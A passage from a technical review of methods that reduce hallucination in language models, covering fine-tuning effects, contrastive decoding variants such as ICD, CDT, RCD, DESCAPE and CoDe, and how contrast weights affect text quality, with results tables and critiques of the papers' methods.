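Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to behaviour cloning, an explanation that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave in a 2023 talk. Fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce an answer whether or not it has already learned the facts in it. If a training biography contains a birth date that the model never learned, the model can lower its loss by becoming more likely to write plausible dates. It then also writes plausible dates for other people it has learned nothing about.

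Controlled experiments support part of this account. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of training examples that contained new facts. The models learned these examples more slowly than familiar ones, and hallucination rose in proportion to how many they learned. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses paired with the unfamiliar examples in its training data.

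In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the training text a model already knew. They split each training answer into claims, wrote five questions about each claim, and had the base model answer every question twice. A claim counted as known if the model could recall it fairly consistently. They then fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on three versions of the data, each with the same 1,777 answers to rewrite and 302 refusals, and asked the fine-tuned models for 500 biographies.

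| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 69.9 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 38.7 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 38.4 |

Their FActScore counts a refusal as fully supported, which explains much of the 31-point gap between the first two rows. Accuracy on the claims the models did make improved by 12 points. The refusals are more informative, because all three models were trained on the same number of them, but the two that were also trained to state unknown facts almost never refused.

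*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares fine-tuning on true text with fine-tuning on text the model wrote itself. Llama-2-7B-Chat's biographies were 31.6% accurate without fine-tuning and 32.9% accurate after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on the model's own biographies, cut down at random to the same number of claims, gave 42.2%. Accuracy was 65.9% when the claims removed were instead those that a probe of the model's internal states classified as false. All these fine-tuned models wrote between 12 and 16 claims per biography, down from 78. Fine-tuning on true text did no harm in this test, perhaps because the original model never declined to write a biography, so fine-tuning could not make it refuse less often.

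Kaplan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on equal numbers of known and unknown facts lowered their model's accuracy on other facts it had known by about 15 points. Fine-tuning on known facts alone caused no such loss. They used their invented place names and random codes to test whether the loss came from behaviour cloning or from interference between similar facts. A million facts about invented names lowered accuracy by 39 points, but a million about random codes lowered it by no more than 4. If behaviour cloning had taught the model a general habit of guessing, the two losses should have been equal, because the model knew neither the names nor the codes.

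These results favour interference, but they cover only questions the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They don't show whether fine-tuning makes a model more likely to attempt questions it could never answer correctly. Behaviour cloning therefore remains a good explanation for the jump in the number of biographies written, while interference better explains errors such as Chuikov's date of death.

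Developers can prevent much of this damage. When Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for drifting from its earlier predictions, the 15-point loss shrank to about 2 points. Comparators therefore compete with better fine-tuning methods as well as the crude one that Zhang and colleagues tried.

### Keeping the truthful model separate

Training a comparator leaves the target's weights alone, so it can't erase the knowledge stored in them. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) offers some evidence that this separation helps. Its method steers a large base model with the difference between a small chat model and its base version. The steered model's answers were 3.2 percentage points more truthful than those of a directly trained chat model at 13 billion parameters, and 6.5 points more truthful at 70 billion. They were also 1.0 and 1.4 points less informative, which may account for a little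 of the gain in truthfulness.

A truthful comparator can still pass on unwanted behavior through its predictions. Suppose the target gives 60% to an opening that declines a request and 40% to one that answers it. Both comparators have learned to always answer, so they give 1% to the opening that declines and 99% to the one that answers. With equal weights, the comparators' effects cancel, and the target still declines 60% of the time. If a developer adds only the truthful comparator, with β = 1, the chance of declining falls to 1.5%.

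The hallucinatory comparator therefore also cancels patterns that both comparators learned in training, though imperfectly when their weights are unequal. Yang and colleagues did not test CDT on biographies, so their results don't show whether it avoids the failure that Zhang and colleagues found.

### The training data

CDT's comparators are trained on 40,000 instructions, each with a true and a false answer. Of these, 30,000 come from HaluEval and cover questions, dialogue and summaries, and 10,000 come from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. The hallucinatory comparator trains on the false answers and the truthful one on the true answers.

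Alpaca has no false answers, so Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write plausible ones containing unverifiable, incorrect or irrelevant information. They also used GPT-4 to expand HaluEval's short true answers to questions, then checked the expanded versions by hand.

The expansion should reduce the length difference between HaluEval's true and false answers. But for these questions, GPT-4 wrote most of the wording of the true answers and ChatGPT wrote the false ones, so the comparison may favour GPT-4's style. The expanded answers may also contain facts that Llama-2-7B doesn't know, and training on such facts teaches a model to guess. Keeping only claims that the base model can recall, as Becker and colleagues do, would be a sensible addition.

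Both comparators are adapters on Llama-2-7B-Base. Like ICD's adapter, they change only the attention layers. The hallucinatory comparator is trained for three passes through the data and the truthful one for two. Training only the attention layers probably limits what the truthful comparator can learn. When Kaplan and colleagues did this with a smaller model, it learned the question-and-answer format but only 1% of the new facts. CDT's truthful comparator may likewise learn mainly how to use information already in the base model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that CDT can't supply knowledge that the models lack.

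### Perturbing the truthful comparator's input

Ordinary fine-tuning on the true answers made the truthful comparator overfit, according to Yang and colleagues. They therefore alter the embeddings of each instruction slightly, using its false answer. With x for the embedded instruction, y⁺ for the true answer, y⁻ for the false one and L for the loss, a training step has three parts:

1. Compute g, the gradient of L(x, y⁻) with respect to the embeddings.
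2. Shift the embeddings by P = ε g/‖g‖.
3. Compute L(x + P, y⁺) and update the adapter to reduce it.

The purpose is to make the comparator give the true answer even when something in the input favours the false one. But the formula appears to shift the input the wrong way. A gradient points towards higher loss, so adding P with a positive ε makes the false answer less likely. Making it more likely would require subtracting P. Yang and colleagues describe ε as a "sign" function, so their program may reverse the direction, but the paper does not say clearly whether it does.

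In RCD, shifting the inputs in the same direction makes the hallucinatory comparator's task harder. CDT trains on the true answer at this point, so the same shift may make the task easier.

Yang and colleagues write that the gradients accumulate over the two calculations. Anyone reproducing the method must therefore discard the adapter's gradient from step 1 before the update, or the truthful comparator will also learn the false answer.

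The perturbation helps slightly. Without it, MC1 falls from 50.74 to 49.57, a drop of about ten questions, and scores on the three other tasks in the ablation fall by 0.5 to 1.1 points. A version that searches for the perturbation in several steps did slightly worse than the single-step version, with an MC1 of 49.83.

### One pair of comparators for several tasks

A false answer may replace one name with another, while a false summary may misstate what a document says. A comparator trained on both kinds of error may learn neither well. ICD's comparator did worse on TruthfulQA when trained on all of HaluEval than when trained on any single part of it. Zhang and colleagues suggested training several experts and anti-experts and choosing among them during decoding. CDT does something similar inside each comparator, using four adapters and a gate that sets how much each one contributes.

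The gate relies partly on a map of the training instructions. To make it, Yang and colleagues run every instruction through the target and take the 4,096 numbers in its last internal state. They compress these to 512 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the instructions differ most. They then fit a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model that treats the instructions as points from 32 overlapping clouds. The centre of each cloud is a prototype:

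Cₖ = Σᵢ rᵢₖhᵢ / Σᵢ rᵢₖ

Here hᵢ is the compressed state of instruction i and rᵢₖ is the probability that it belongs to cloud k. An instruction between two clouds counts partly towards both.

The gate combines a token's internal vector x with the prototype C nearest to the instruction:

G(x) = softmax([(1 − μ)x + μCW_C]W_g + noise)

The matrices W_C and W_g are learned during training. W_C makes the prototype the same size as the token's vector, and W_g turns the mixture into one score per adapter. Yang and colleagues set μ to 0.1, so the token's vector gets nine times the weight of the prototype. The random noise added during training is meant to spread the work among the adapters.

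Suppose the instruction is to summarize a news report. With invented numbers, a comparator handles it as follows:

1. The target reads the instruction, and the program compresses its internal state to 512 numbers.
2. The program measures the distance from this point to all 32 prototypes and picks the nearest, which here lies among other requests for summaries.
3. The gate mixes the prototype with the vector of the token it is processing and gives the four adapters scores of 0.2, −0.1, 1.5 and 0.4.
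4. The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 15%, 11%, 55% and 18%.
5. All four adapters process the token. For one number in the layer's output, they propose changes of 0.10, −0.20, 0.30 and 0.05, which have a weighted average of 0.17.
6. The program multiplies the average by 4, a fixed scale for the adapters, and adds the result, about 0.67, to the output of the frozen layer.

The third adapter dominates in this example because Yang and colleagues found that it contributes most to summaries in both comparators. In the truthful comparator, the first adapter is most active in open-ended writing and the fourth on TruthfulQA. Nobody assigned these roles, so the gate learned to distinguish the tasks.

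### Results against ICD

Yang and colleagues tested CDT with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the target model. Besides TruthfulQA, they used 1,000 news articles from XSUM, 616 dialogues with supporting facts, and 600 general instructions from Alpaca. ROUGE-L measures how much of an output's wording matches a reference answer, and BERTScore compares their meaning. FactKB and DAE are trained models that estimate factual consistency.

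| Test | Score | Target alone | ICD | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | MC1 | 37.62 | 46.32 | 50.74 |
| TruthfulQA | MC2 | 54.60 | 69.08 | 75.96 |
| TruthfulQA | MC3 | 28.12 | 41.25 | 50.97 |
| XSUM | ROUGE-L | 13.29 | 16.85 | 16.33 |
| XSUM | BERTScore | 82.50 | 84.06 | 86.44 |
| XSUM | FactKB | 38.79 | 70.26 | 73.66 |
| Dialogue | ROUGE-L | 9.85 | 11.53 | 12.16 |
| Dialogue | BERTScore | 81.33 | 84.03 | 85.47 |
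| Dialogue | FactKB | 70.54 | 75.32 | 77.42 |
| Dialogue | DAE | 40.19 | 45.02 | 47.39 |
| General instructions | ROUGE-L | 19.67 | 23.88 | 23.90 |
| General instructions | BERTScore | 81.25 | 84.87 | 86.06 |
| General instructions | FactKB | 76.43 | 83.52 | 85.82 |
| General instructions | DAE | 50.62 | 55.16 | 56.50 |

CDT beat ICD on every listed measure except ROUGE-L for summaries, and was also better at recognising hallucinations. Its lead was largest on TruthfulQA, where it answered about 36 more of the 817 questions correctly by MC1. These results don't establish that a truthful comparator is necessary, because RCD, which only subtracts and has no truthful comparator, reached an MC1 of 50.06 with the same target model, about six questions behind CDT.

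The advantage over ICD may not extend to other models. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues report a gain of 15.6 points on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice task. Zhang and colleagues report gains of 18.9 to 22.1 points from ICD on the three scores, so ICD seems to have helped Mistral more.

CDT raises FactKB on summaries from 38.79 to 73.66. DoLa reaches 65.13 in the same comparison, so about three quarters of CDT's gain on this measure is available without training a comparator.

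CDT also benefited from training data that closely matches the tests. When Yang and colleagues removed the Alpaca instructions from the training set, CDT's DAE score on general instructions fell to 54.24, below ICD's 55.16.

The sample outputs are less impressive than the scores. Yang and colleagues present one CDT summary as correcting the target's errors, and it correctly reports that a woman died of multiple stab wounds. But it says she died in "Headless Valley", while the article says Gleadless Valley. In a dialogue about the film *Valkyrie*, CDT correctly names the actor Tom Wilkinson but calls the film "Valhalla". Yang and colleagues don't mark either name as an error.

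### What each part contributes

The next table shows how CDT's scores changed when Yang and colleagues removed or modified parts of it. The first column of scores is for recognising hallucinated dialogue replies.

| Version | Recognition (F1) | TruthfulQA (MC1) | XSUM (BERTScore) | General instructions (DAE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 51.58 | 37.62 | 82.50 | 50.62 |
| Full CDT | 65.77 | 50.74 | 86.44 | 56.50 |
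| No hallucinatory comparator | 62.05 | 39.53 | 84.97 | 52.12 |
| No truthful comparator | 54.61 | 48.38 | 83.22 | 55.09 |
| Hallucinatory comparator built on the chat model | 64.03 | 48.36 | 85.15 | 55.74 |
| Truthful comparator built on the chat model | 65.75 | 50.67 | 86.69 | 56.58 |
| One adapter, no gate | 62.94 | 48.82 | 83.36 | 54.75 |
| Gate without prototypes | 64.06 | 49.14 | 85.09 | 55.43 |

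On TruthfulQA, CDT gets about 92 fewer questions right without the hallucinatory comparator and about 19 fewer without the truthful one. The truthful comparator matters more for summaries and much more for recognising hallucinations, where CDT without it is only three points better than the target model alone. These results seem to favour using both comparators, though they partly reflect the contrast weights, since a comparator with almost no weight can't contribute much however good it is. The hallucinatory comparator has twenty times the weight of the truthful one on TruthfulQA, while the truthful comparator has two hundred times the weight of the hallucinatory one on summaries.

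Removing the hallucinatory comparator's penalty lowered BERTScore on summaries by 1.47 points, which is hard to reconcile with the penalty's weight, γ, of only 0.01. At that weight, if the comparator assigns one word a hundred times the probability of another, the rule lowers the first word's probability by less than 5% relative to the second, which should rarely change the text. CDT samples its summaries from the adjusted probabilities, so chance could explain some of the difference.

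Building the truthful comparator on the chat model instead of the base model made almost no difference. Doing the same for the hallucinatory comparator made results worse, as one would expect if it helps partly because it lacks the assistant training. The table could also be read as showing that the ordinary chat model replaced each comparator, in which case the truthful comparator's training would contribute almost nothing. The accompanying text refers to replacing the base model, which supports the first reading, but this is worth checking before training a truthful comparator.

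The gate helps on every task, and most on summaries, where BERTScore falls by 3.08 points with a single adapter. However, four adapters have four times as many trainable parameters as one of the same size. Yang and colleagues didn't compare them with one larger adapter, so some of the gain may come from the extra capacity. Keeping the gate but removing the prototypes lowers the score by 1.35 points on summaries and 1.60 on TruthfulQA.

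The choice of training data has a clearer effect. The table gives the loss in points when Yang and colleagues left out each kind of data.

| Data left out | Recognition in dialogue | TruthfulQA | XSUM | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 1.37 | 2.62 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| Dialogue | 3.24 | 1.81 | 1.06 | 1.79 |
| Summaries | 1.72 | 1.47 | 1.99 | 1.84 |
| General instructions | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 2.26 |

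Performance on each task drops most when that task's own data is left out, though each task's data also helps the other tasks a little. A developer who wants to improve performance on one task should therefore start by collecting false and true answers for that task.

### Retrieving predictions from verified answers

A truthful signal can come from the target's own predictions instead of a fine-tuned model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025) run the target on answers that people have verified. For each position in an answer, they save an embedding of the preceding eight tokens and the target's logits for the next token.

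When the target later writes an answer, the program embeds its last eight tokens and looks for similar passages in the store. It uses every match with a cosine similarity above a threshold, typically 0.7, and averages the matches' logits, giving closer matches more weight:

new logits = target's logits + α × average of the stored logits

This rule is CDT's without the hallucinatory comparator, with α in place of β and the truthful probabilities taken from a store. If nothing in the store is similar enough, the target's logits don't change. In one example, the target would begin an answer with "The Yeti", but the stored logits shift the choice towards "The coelacanth", which is correct.

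Each answer supplies many positions, so ten verified answers give more than 300 entries, which is enough for most of the benefit. A judge model rated whether written answers to the last 417 questions of TruthfulQA were truthful and informative. The table gives the percentage rated truthful multiplied by the percentage rated informative. The verified answers in the last column come from WikiQA, a different set of questions.

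| Target | Greedy | Answers from TruthfulQA | Answers from WikiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.1 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.7 | 57.9 | 57.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.3 | 63.3 | 62.1 |

The gains are modest but appear in all four models. For three of them, at least half the gain remains when the stored answers are for other questions. Those answers are very unlikely to contain the specific facts needed for TruthfulQA, so the stored logits must partly reflect something more general, such as how careful answers are worded.

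The store can also contain falsehoods, because it records what the target predicted while processing a true answer, and that prediction may differ from the word that actually came next. If the target predicted a myth at that point, the store will reinforce the myth. An older method, kNN-LM, avoids this problem by storing the correct words, but it produced smaller gains in these tests.

The procedure mostly changes tokens the model is uncertain about. For Qwen2.5-7B, it changed 37% of tokens in the most uncertain quarter of decoding steps and almost none in the most certain half. Looking up matches takes about five milliseconds per token, but the store takes up 12 gigabytes for only 100 TruthfulQA answers. Nguyen and colleagues did not test longer texts such as biographies.

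*Monitoring Decoding* (2025) describes a more direct outside check that judges the factuality of a partial answer while the target model is still generating it. The paper reports gains of 15% on TruthfulQA and 23% on TriviaQA with Gemma-2.

### Scoring candidate tokens with a probe

In September 2026, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, introduced DESCAPE, which takes its signal from inside the target. They first switch off the feed-forward parts of several neighbouring layers, which help the model recall facts, and find the group whose removal most reduces the probability of correct answers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this is layers 12 to 18. The signal for a candidate token is then

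s = log p(token) − log p(token with those parts switched off)

It is near zero for words such as "the" and higher for names and numbers, which depend more on recall. But Ryu and colleagues also found that unusually high values are more common for hallucinated tokens than for correct ones. They therefore reward a moderate signal and penalize a very high one:

- If s is between 0.5 and 3.0, the token's log-probability gets a bonus of 0.3.
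- If s is above 3.0, the log-probability falls by half the excess.

Calculating the signal directly would mean running the model twice, so a small trained probe predicts it from the target's internal state and the candidate token. Beam search then keeps the five best partial answers at each step.

One of their test questions asks which Northern European country has scored best since 2015 in PISA, an international test of school pupils. The right answer is Estonia, but the model gives Finland a higher probability. Suppose Finland has a probability of 50% and a signal of 5, while Estonia has a probability of 30% and a signal of 2. Finland's log score is −0.69 − 1.0 = −1.69 and Estonia's is −1.20 + 0.3 = −0.90, so Estonia ranks first.

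An ordinary contrastive method would do the opposite. If its comparator were the model with the layers switched off, the (1 + α), −α rule with α = 1 would add the whole signal to each log-probability, giving Finland a score of 4.31 and Estonia 0.80. This challenges methods that assume the best token is always the one that gains most over a weakened model.

The results vary greatly between target models. FActScore rose from 47.1 to 67.2 for Llama-3.1, but only from 47.0 to 47.9 for Mistral and from 40.7 to 40.8 for Qwen2.5. For Mistral and Qwen2.5, ordinary beam search scored slightly higher than DESCAPE. On TruthfulQA, the product of truthfulness and informativeness rose by 1.8 to 4.1 points for all three models. But Llama-3.1's gain came entirely from more informative answers, since its truthfulness fell from 62.9% to 62.0%.

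DESCAPE lowered Llama-3.1's exact-match score on short-answer questions from Natural Questions from 10.1% to 1.8%, partly because it produced longer answers, which can't match a short reference exactly. In a separate test, telling the model to give only a name or short phrase raised DESCAPE's score by 13 points.

It is also unclear how much of the large gain on biographies comes from the signal. In a smaller test with Llama-3.1, Ryu and colleagues ran the same search without the bonus or penalty and got a FActScore of 57.8. Adding both raised it to 61.6, a gain of 3.8 points compared with 20.1 in the main test. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1, the probe scored 48.5, slightly higher than the 46.7 for the true signal it was trained to predict, so the gains may not depend on measuring the signal accurately.

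## Setting the strength without damaging the text

Nearly every method described so far needs a contrast weight, and setting it too high damages the writing. Yang and colleagues point out that a hallucinatory comparator's predictions still reflect grammar and common sense, so subtracting them penalizes those too. Zhang and colleagues warn that indiscriminate subtraction causes "catastrophic damage in generation quality". The plausibility cutoff limits the damage, but the developer still has to choose the weight.

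### How subtraction penalizes an obvious answer

Subtraction can also penalize facts because they are well known. In *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) call this "obvious blindness". Their example is a question whose clues point to bees. A small model already gives "Bees" a high probability, and only the large model also considers "Invertebrates". Subtracting the small model's scores therefore puts "Invertebrates" first, which is a poor answer because many invertebrates can't fly.

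Suppose the target gives "Bees" 60% and "Invertebrates" 10%, while the comparator gives them 60% and 1%. Under the (1 + α), −α rule, "Bees" scores 0.60 at every α because both models give it the same probability. "Invertebrates" scores 0.32 at α = 0.5 and 1.0 at α = 1, overtaking "Bees" once α passes about 0.78. A cutoff of δ = 0.1 doesn't remove "Invertebrates", which needs only 6% to pass. A hallucinatory comparator could likewise let a wrong answer overtake any fact to which it still gives as much probability as the target does.

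Chang and colleagues also explain why the risk grows so quickly with the weight. Assume that each token's logit changes in a straight line as models get larger, with size on a logarithmic scale. Subtracting a small model from a large one then gives the logits of a hypothetical model that is larger still. If λ is the weight on the small model, the size of the hypothetical model is

large size × (large size / small size)^(λ / (1 − λ))

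For one of their pairs, whose models have 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters, λ = 0.25 corresponds to a model with about 32 billion parameters, λ = 0.5 to 680 billion, and λ = 0.8 to 650 quadrillion. It is reasonable to extend a trend from two points to 32 billion parameters, but not to 650 quadrillion. The formula breaks down at λ = 1, where the net exponent is zero. These figures don't apply to a comparator trained to fabricate, because it differs from the target in more than size, but a larger weight still means a longer extrapolation.

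### Signs of damage

Damage takes several forms, and a measure that catches one can miss another.

| Symptom | How the comparison can cause it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or ungrammatical words | Ordinary words lose their lead over rare ones | Perplexity under a separate model, plus human reading |
| Repetition | A high net exponent makes likely words likelier still | Share of repeated word sequences |
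| Short answers | A comparator trained on long answers rarely stops early, so subtracting it favours stopping | Words and facts per answer |
| Evasive answers | A comparator that never declines makes declining look better | Refusal rate and share of informative answers |
| Lost variety | A high net exponent concentrates probability on a few words | Different word sequences across several answers |
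| Lost ability | The comparator still knows the right answer | Accuracy on general tests |

Relying on one measure of text quality is risky. When Li and colleagues removed the cutoff from contrastive decoding, diversity rose from 0.89 to 1.0, but coherence fell from 0.69 to 0.23, a measure of similarity to human writing fell from 0.92 to 0.01, and perplexity rose from about 18 to 200,000. Diversity rose because the text had become nonsense, which rarely repeats itself. Low perplexity can also mislead, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

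How evasive the model becomes depends strongly on the weight γ. Suppose the target gives a 20% probability to an opening that declines the request and 80% to one that answers it, while the comparator has learned to answer 99% of the time. Under CDT's rule without a truthful comparator, the chance of declining rises to 44% at γ = 0.25, 71% at γ = 0.5 and 96% at γ = 1. When writing biographies with ICD, though, the model declined only slightly more often than without it.

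Evasive answers can score well on a test of truthfulness. Sheng and colleagues used three methods to generate answers to TruthfulQA questions and two fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models to judge them.

| Method | True | Informative | Both | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | 70.2% | 42.3% | 19.2% | 30.0% |
| ICD | 62.9% | 77.7% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| RCD | 68.1% | 79.7% | 47.7% | 23.1% |

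Contrastive decoding gave the most true answers, but about half of all its answers were true and uninformative. As Sheng and colleagues note, the judge often counts a refusal as fully true. They describe the "both" column as a harmonic mean, though its values only make sense as the share of answers that were true and informative. They give no figures for the target model alone, so we can't tell whether either ICD or RCD made its answers more evasive.

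### CDT's published settings

Yang and colleagues used grid search to choose different settings for each task. The table shows how those settings affect four ordinary words that all three models give probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% before any temperature change.

| Task | β | γ | δ | Net exponent | 60% word | 30% word | 8% word | 2% word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | −0.9 | 3% | 6% | 20% | 70% |
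| Summaries (XSUM) | 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2.99 | 89% | 11% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Dialogue (KNIGHT-Gen) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 61% | 31% | 8% | 0 |
| General instructions (Alpaca-Gen) | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 |

For the two tasks that ask the model to recognise hallucinations, β and γ are both 0.5, so the net exponent is 1.

The TruthfulQA setting would ruin generated text, because it favours the least likely word and has no cutoff to exclude absurd ones. It works on the multiple-choice test because the model only scores answers that people have written in good English. ICD's and RCD's TruthfulQA settings have net exponents of 0 and −0.6. For biographies, which the model has to write itself, Zhang and colleagues switched to a net exponent of 1 and turned the cutoff on. A developer who reuses weights that scored well on multiple choice in a chatbot could get very bad text.

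On summaries, CDT mainly sharpens the distribution. Yang and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.95. If the truthful comparator agreed completely with the target, CDT would be equivalent to sampling from the target alone at a temperature of about 0.32, apart from the cutoff. Some of CDT's gain may therefore come from less random sampling. The hallucinatory comparator only changes the net exponent from 3 to 2.99, so the reported loss of 1.47 BERTScore points without it is even harder to explain.

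The dialogue setting is the safest of the four because it barely affects ordinary words. With the setting for general instructions, a word with a tenth of the leading word's probability is as likely to appear as the leading word, so keeping the text natural depends mostly on the cutoff.

When Yang and colleagues removed the cutoff, the DAE score on general instructions fell only from 56.50 to 56.12. This is surprising, because removing it should make all 32,000 of Llama-2's tokens eligible at a net exponent of zero, the conditions under which Li and colleagues got nonsense. A top-k or top-p filter might still have been active, though the published settings list only a temperature. Until someone explains the result, it would be unwise to treat the cutoff as optional.

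Removing a comparator also changes the net exponent, which makes the ablations harder to interpret. On general instructions, removing the truthful comparator changes it from 0 to −1, and removing the hallucinatory one changes it to 2. Yang and colleagues don't mention adjusting the remaining weight. The drops in DAE, 1.4 and 4.4 points respectively, could therefore reflect a change in sharpness as well as the loss of information about truth.

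### Effects on fluency and general ability

Yang and colleagues write that CDT maintains fluency and diversity, but they measure neither directly. Their scores compare outputs with reference texts or check factual consistency. The evidence for ICD is better because Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare ICD's biographies of 80 people with those the target model wrote under greedy decoding.

| Question to GPT-4 | ICD better | Tie | Greedy better |
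|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more factual? | 32 | 31 | 17 |
| Which is more fluent? | 17 | 48 | 15 |
| Which keeps better to the topic? | 16 | 50 | 14 |

GPT-4 was instructed to pick a winner every time, so the ties probably come from asking it twice with the order reversed. The results suggest that serious damage to fluency is unlikely, at least at a net exponent of 1, but 80 comparisons are too few to detect a slight loss. The advantage in factuality is also less certain than it looks, since chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 32 to 17 about one time in twenty.

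Zhang and colleagues tested general ability with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and ARC, a set of school science questions. Sheng and colleagues later ran similar tests that included RCD. Both teams used Llama-2-7B-Chat with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | Team | Target alone | ICD | RCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Zhang and colleagues | 46.35 | 46.02 | – |
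| MMLU | Sheng and colleagues | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.2 |
| ARC | Zhang and colleagues | 66.41 | 67.29 | – |
| ARC-Challenge | Sheng and colleagues | 54.8 | 49.8 | 55.0 |

Both teams found that ICD barely lowers scores on MMLU. On the ARC science questions, Zhang and colleagues found a gain of about one point, while Sheng and colleagues found a loss of five. Their baselines differ by more than 11 points, so they probably didn't use the same test. Zhang and colleagues may have included ARC's easier set of questions. Neither team reports the contrast weight it used, and a higher weight in Sheng and colleagues' rerun could also explain the loss.

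A loss on hard science questions is plausible, because training a comparator on false trivia won't necessarily make it forget science. Sheng and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, so an independent rerun would be useful. Until then, developers shouldn't assume that ICD leaves general ability intact. Zhang and colleagues also report that ICD raised the target's win rate against GPT-4-turbo from 4.91% to 5.17% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following general instructions, but this change is too small to mean much.

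### What happens as the strength rises

Multiple-choice scores are a poor way to detect damage to the text. *SH2* (2024) describes a method that highlights the words in a question that are hardest for the model to predict, then contrasts the model's predictions with and without the highlighting. On TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B's MC2 score kept improving as the contrast was weighted more heavily, even when it was strong enough to overwhelm the model's original probabilities.

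When Sheng and colleagues varied RCD's weight from 1 to 2, MC1 began to fall above 1.6, although MC2 and MC3 still rose slightly. They attribute the fall to penalizing correct tokens. The net exponent was already well below zero by then. Multiple-choice accuracy can therefore peak at a far higher weight than the one at which the generated text starts to get worse.

The limit for written text seems to be much lower. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) contrasts a small model with its version from before alignment training to write training examples for a larger model. Text quality, as scored by a reward model, stayed high for contrast weights from 0 to 0.5 and then dropped sharply. Response length hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only length would have missed the drop. The exact threshold may not apply to other comparators, since these tests didn't involve hallucination.

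Chang and colleagues examined both factuality and variety on FactualityPrompts, a test of open-ended writing. In ordinary top-p sampling, lowering p leaves fewer words to choose from, which makes the text more factual but less varied. A strict plausibility cutoff also reduces variety.

They fix this by changing the comparator. They use models of intermediate sizes to estimate what each token's probability would approach as model size increases, then retrain the small model so that subtracting it gives roughly that result. For "Bees", the probability keeps rising with model size, so the method predicts a high value. Combined with a self-adjusting version of top-p, the method gave Pythia 6.9B the factuality of ordinary sampling at p = 0.4 with the variety of sampling at p = 0.7. This is a stronger result than higher factuality alone, which a developer can always get by lowering p.

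### Faithful but unnatural answers

Answers based on a document have a similar problem. In *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind CDT, tested ten existing decoding methods on conversations in which the model receives a passage of relevant information. They call a reply expressive if it is varied, fits the conversation and uses the passage without copying it. The table below shows some of their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with higher scores better in every column.

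| Method | Variety | Fit with conversation | Use without copying | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 31.4 | 57.3 | 30.0 | 86.9 |
| Top-k sampling | 36.2 | 57.2 | 34.5 | 75.3 |
| Context-aware decoding | 29.2 | 52.8 | 21.7 | 90.4 |
| CoDe (their method) | 35.6 | 57.6 | 29.9 | 90.8 |

Context-aware decoding, which subtracts the predictions the model makes without the passage, was more faithful than greedy decoding but worse on all three measures of expressiveness. These measures also fell in the five other models tested. With the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, the share of replies judged faithful didn't improve either. In one example, a user asks for famous Madonna songs, and context-aware decoding copies a sentence about her albums from the passage.

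Without any comparator, greedy decoding scored 11.6 points higher on faithfulness than top-k sampling. This supports the suspicion that part of CDT's gain on summaries comes from less random sampling.

CoDe, short for Collaborative Decoding, adds the predictions made without the passage instead of subtracting them:

score = w × logit with the passage + (1 − w) × logit without it

CoDe recalculates the weight w, which is between 0 and 1, for every token. In context-aware decoding with α = 1, the corresponding w would be 2. CoDe raises w when the model is more confident with the passage than without it, or when the two sets of predictions differ widely. It measures confidence by dividing the highest token probability by the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and taking the square root of the result. Suppose the highest probability is 80% and the entropy is 1 bit with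 the passage, and they are 40% and 2.5 bits without it. If the divergence between the two sets of predictions is 0.3 and CoDe's scale factor is 1, w is about 0.75.

A final step reranks the leading candidates, favouring words that resemble the passage or attend strongly to it. Most of the faithfulness comes from this step. Without it, only 85.5% of replies were judged faithful, slightly fewer than with greedy decoding. Removing the predictions made without the passage hardly affected faithfulness or variety but led to more copying.

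Five people also compared replies to 200 test prompts. They chose CoDe's replies 5.5 times as often as those of context-aware decoding for creativity, and 1.5 times as often as those of greedy decoding for naturalness. So readers notice the stiffness that the automatic measures detect. However, CoDe can't correct a false passage, because its reranking favours whatever the passage contains.

### Intervening only where it helps

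Most words don't need correcting, so another way to limit damage is to apply the comparison to fewer of them. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking by Subtraction*, intervene only when the model is unsure. They measure confidence at each step from the k most probable tokens:

confidence = −(1/k) × sum of log p over the k most probable tokens

A high value means high confidence, because when one token dominates, the others have very small probabilities, and their negative logarithms raise the average. With k = 2, probabilities of 98% and 1% give 2.3, while 50% and 40% give 0.8.

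The method works as follows:

1. It keeps the confidence values of recent tokens and sets a low and a high threshold from their distribution.
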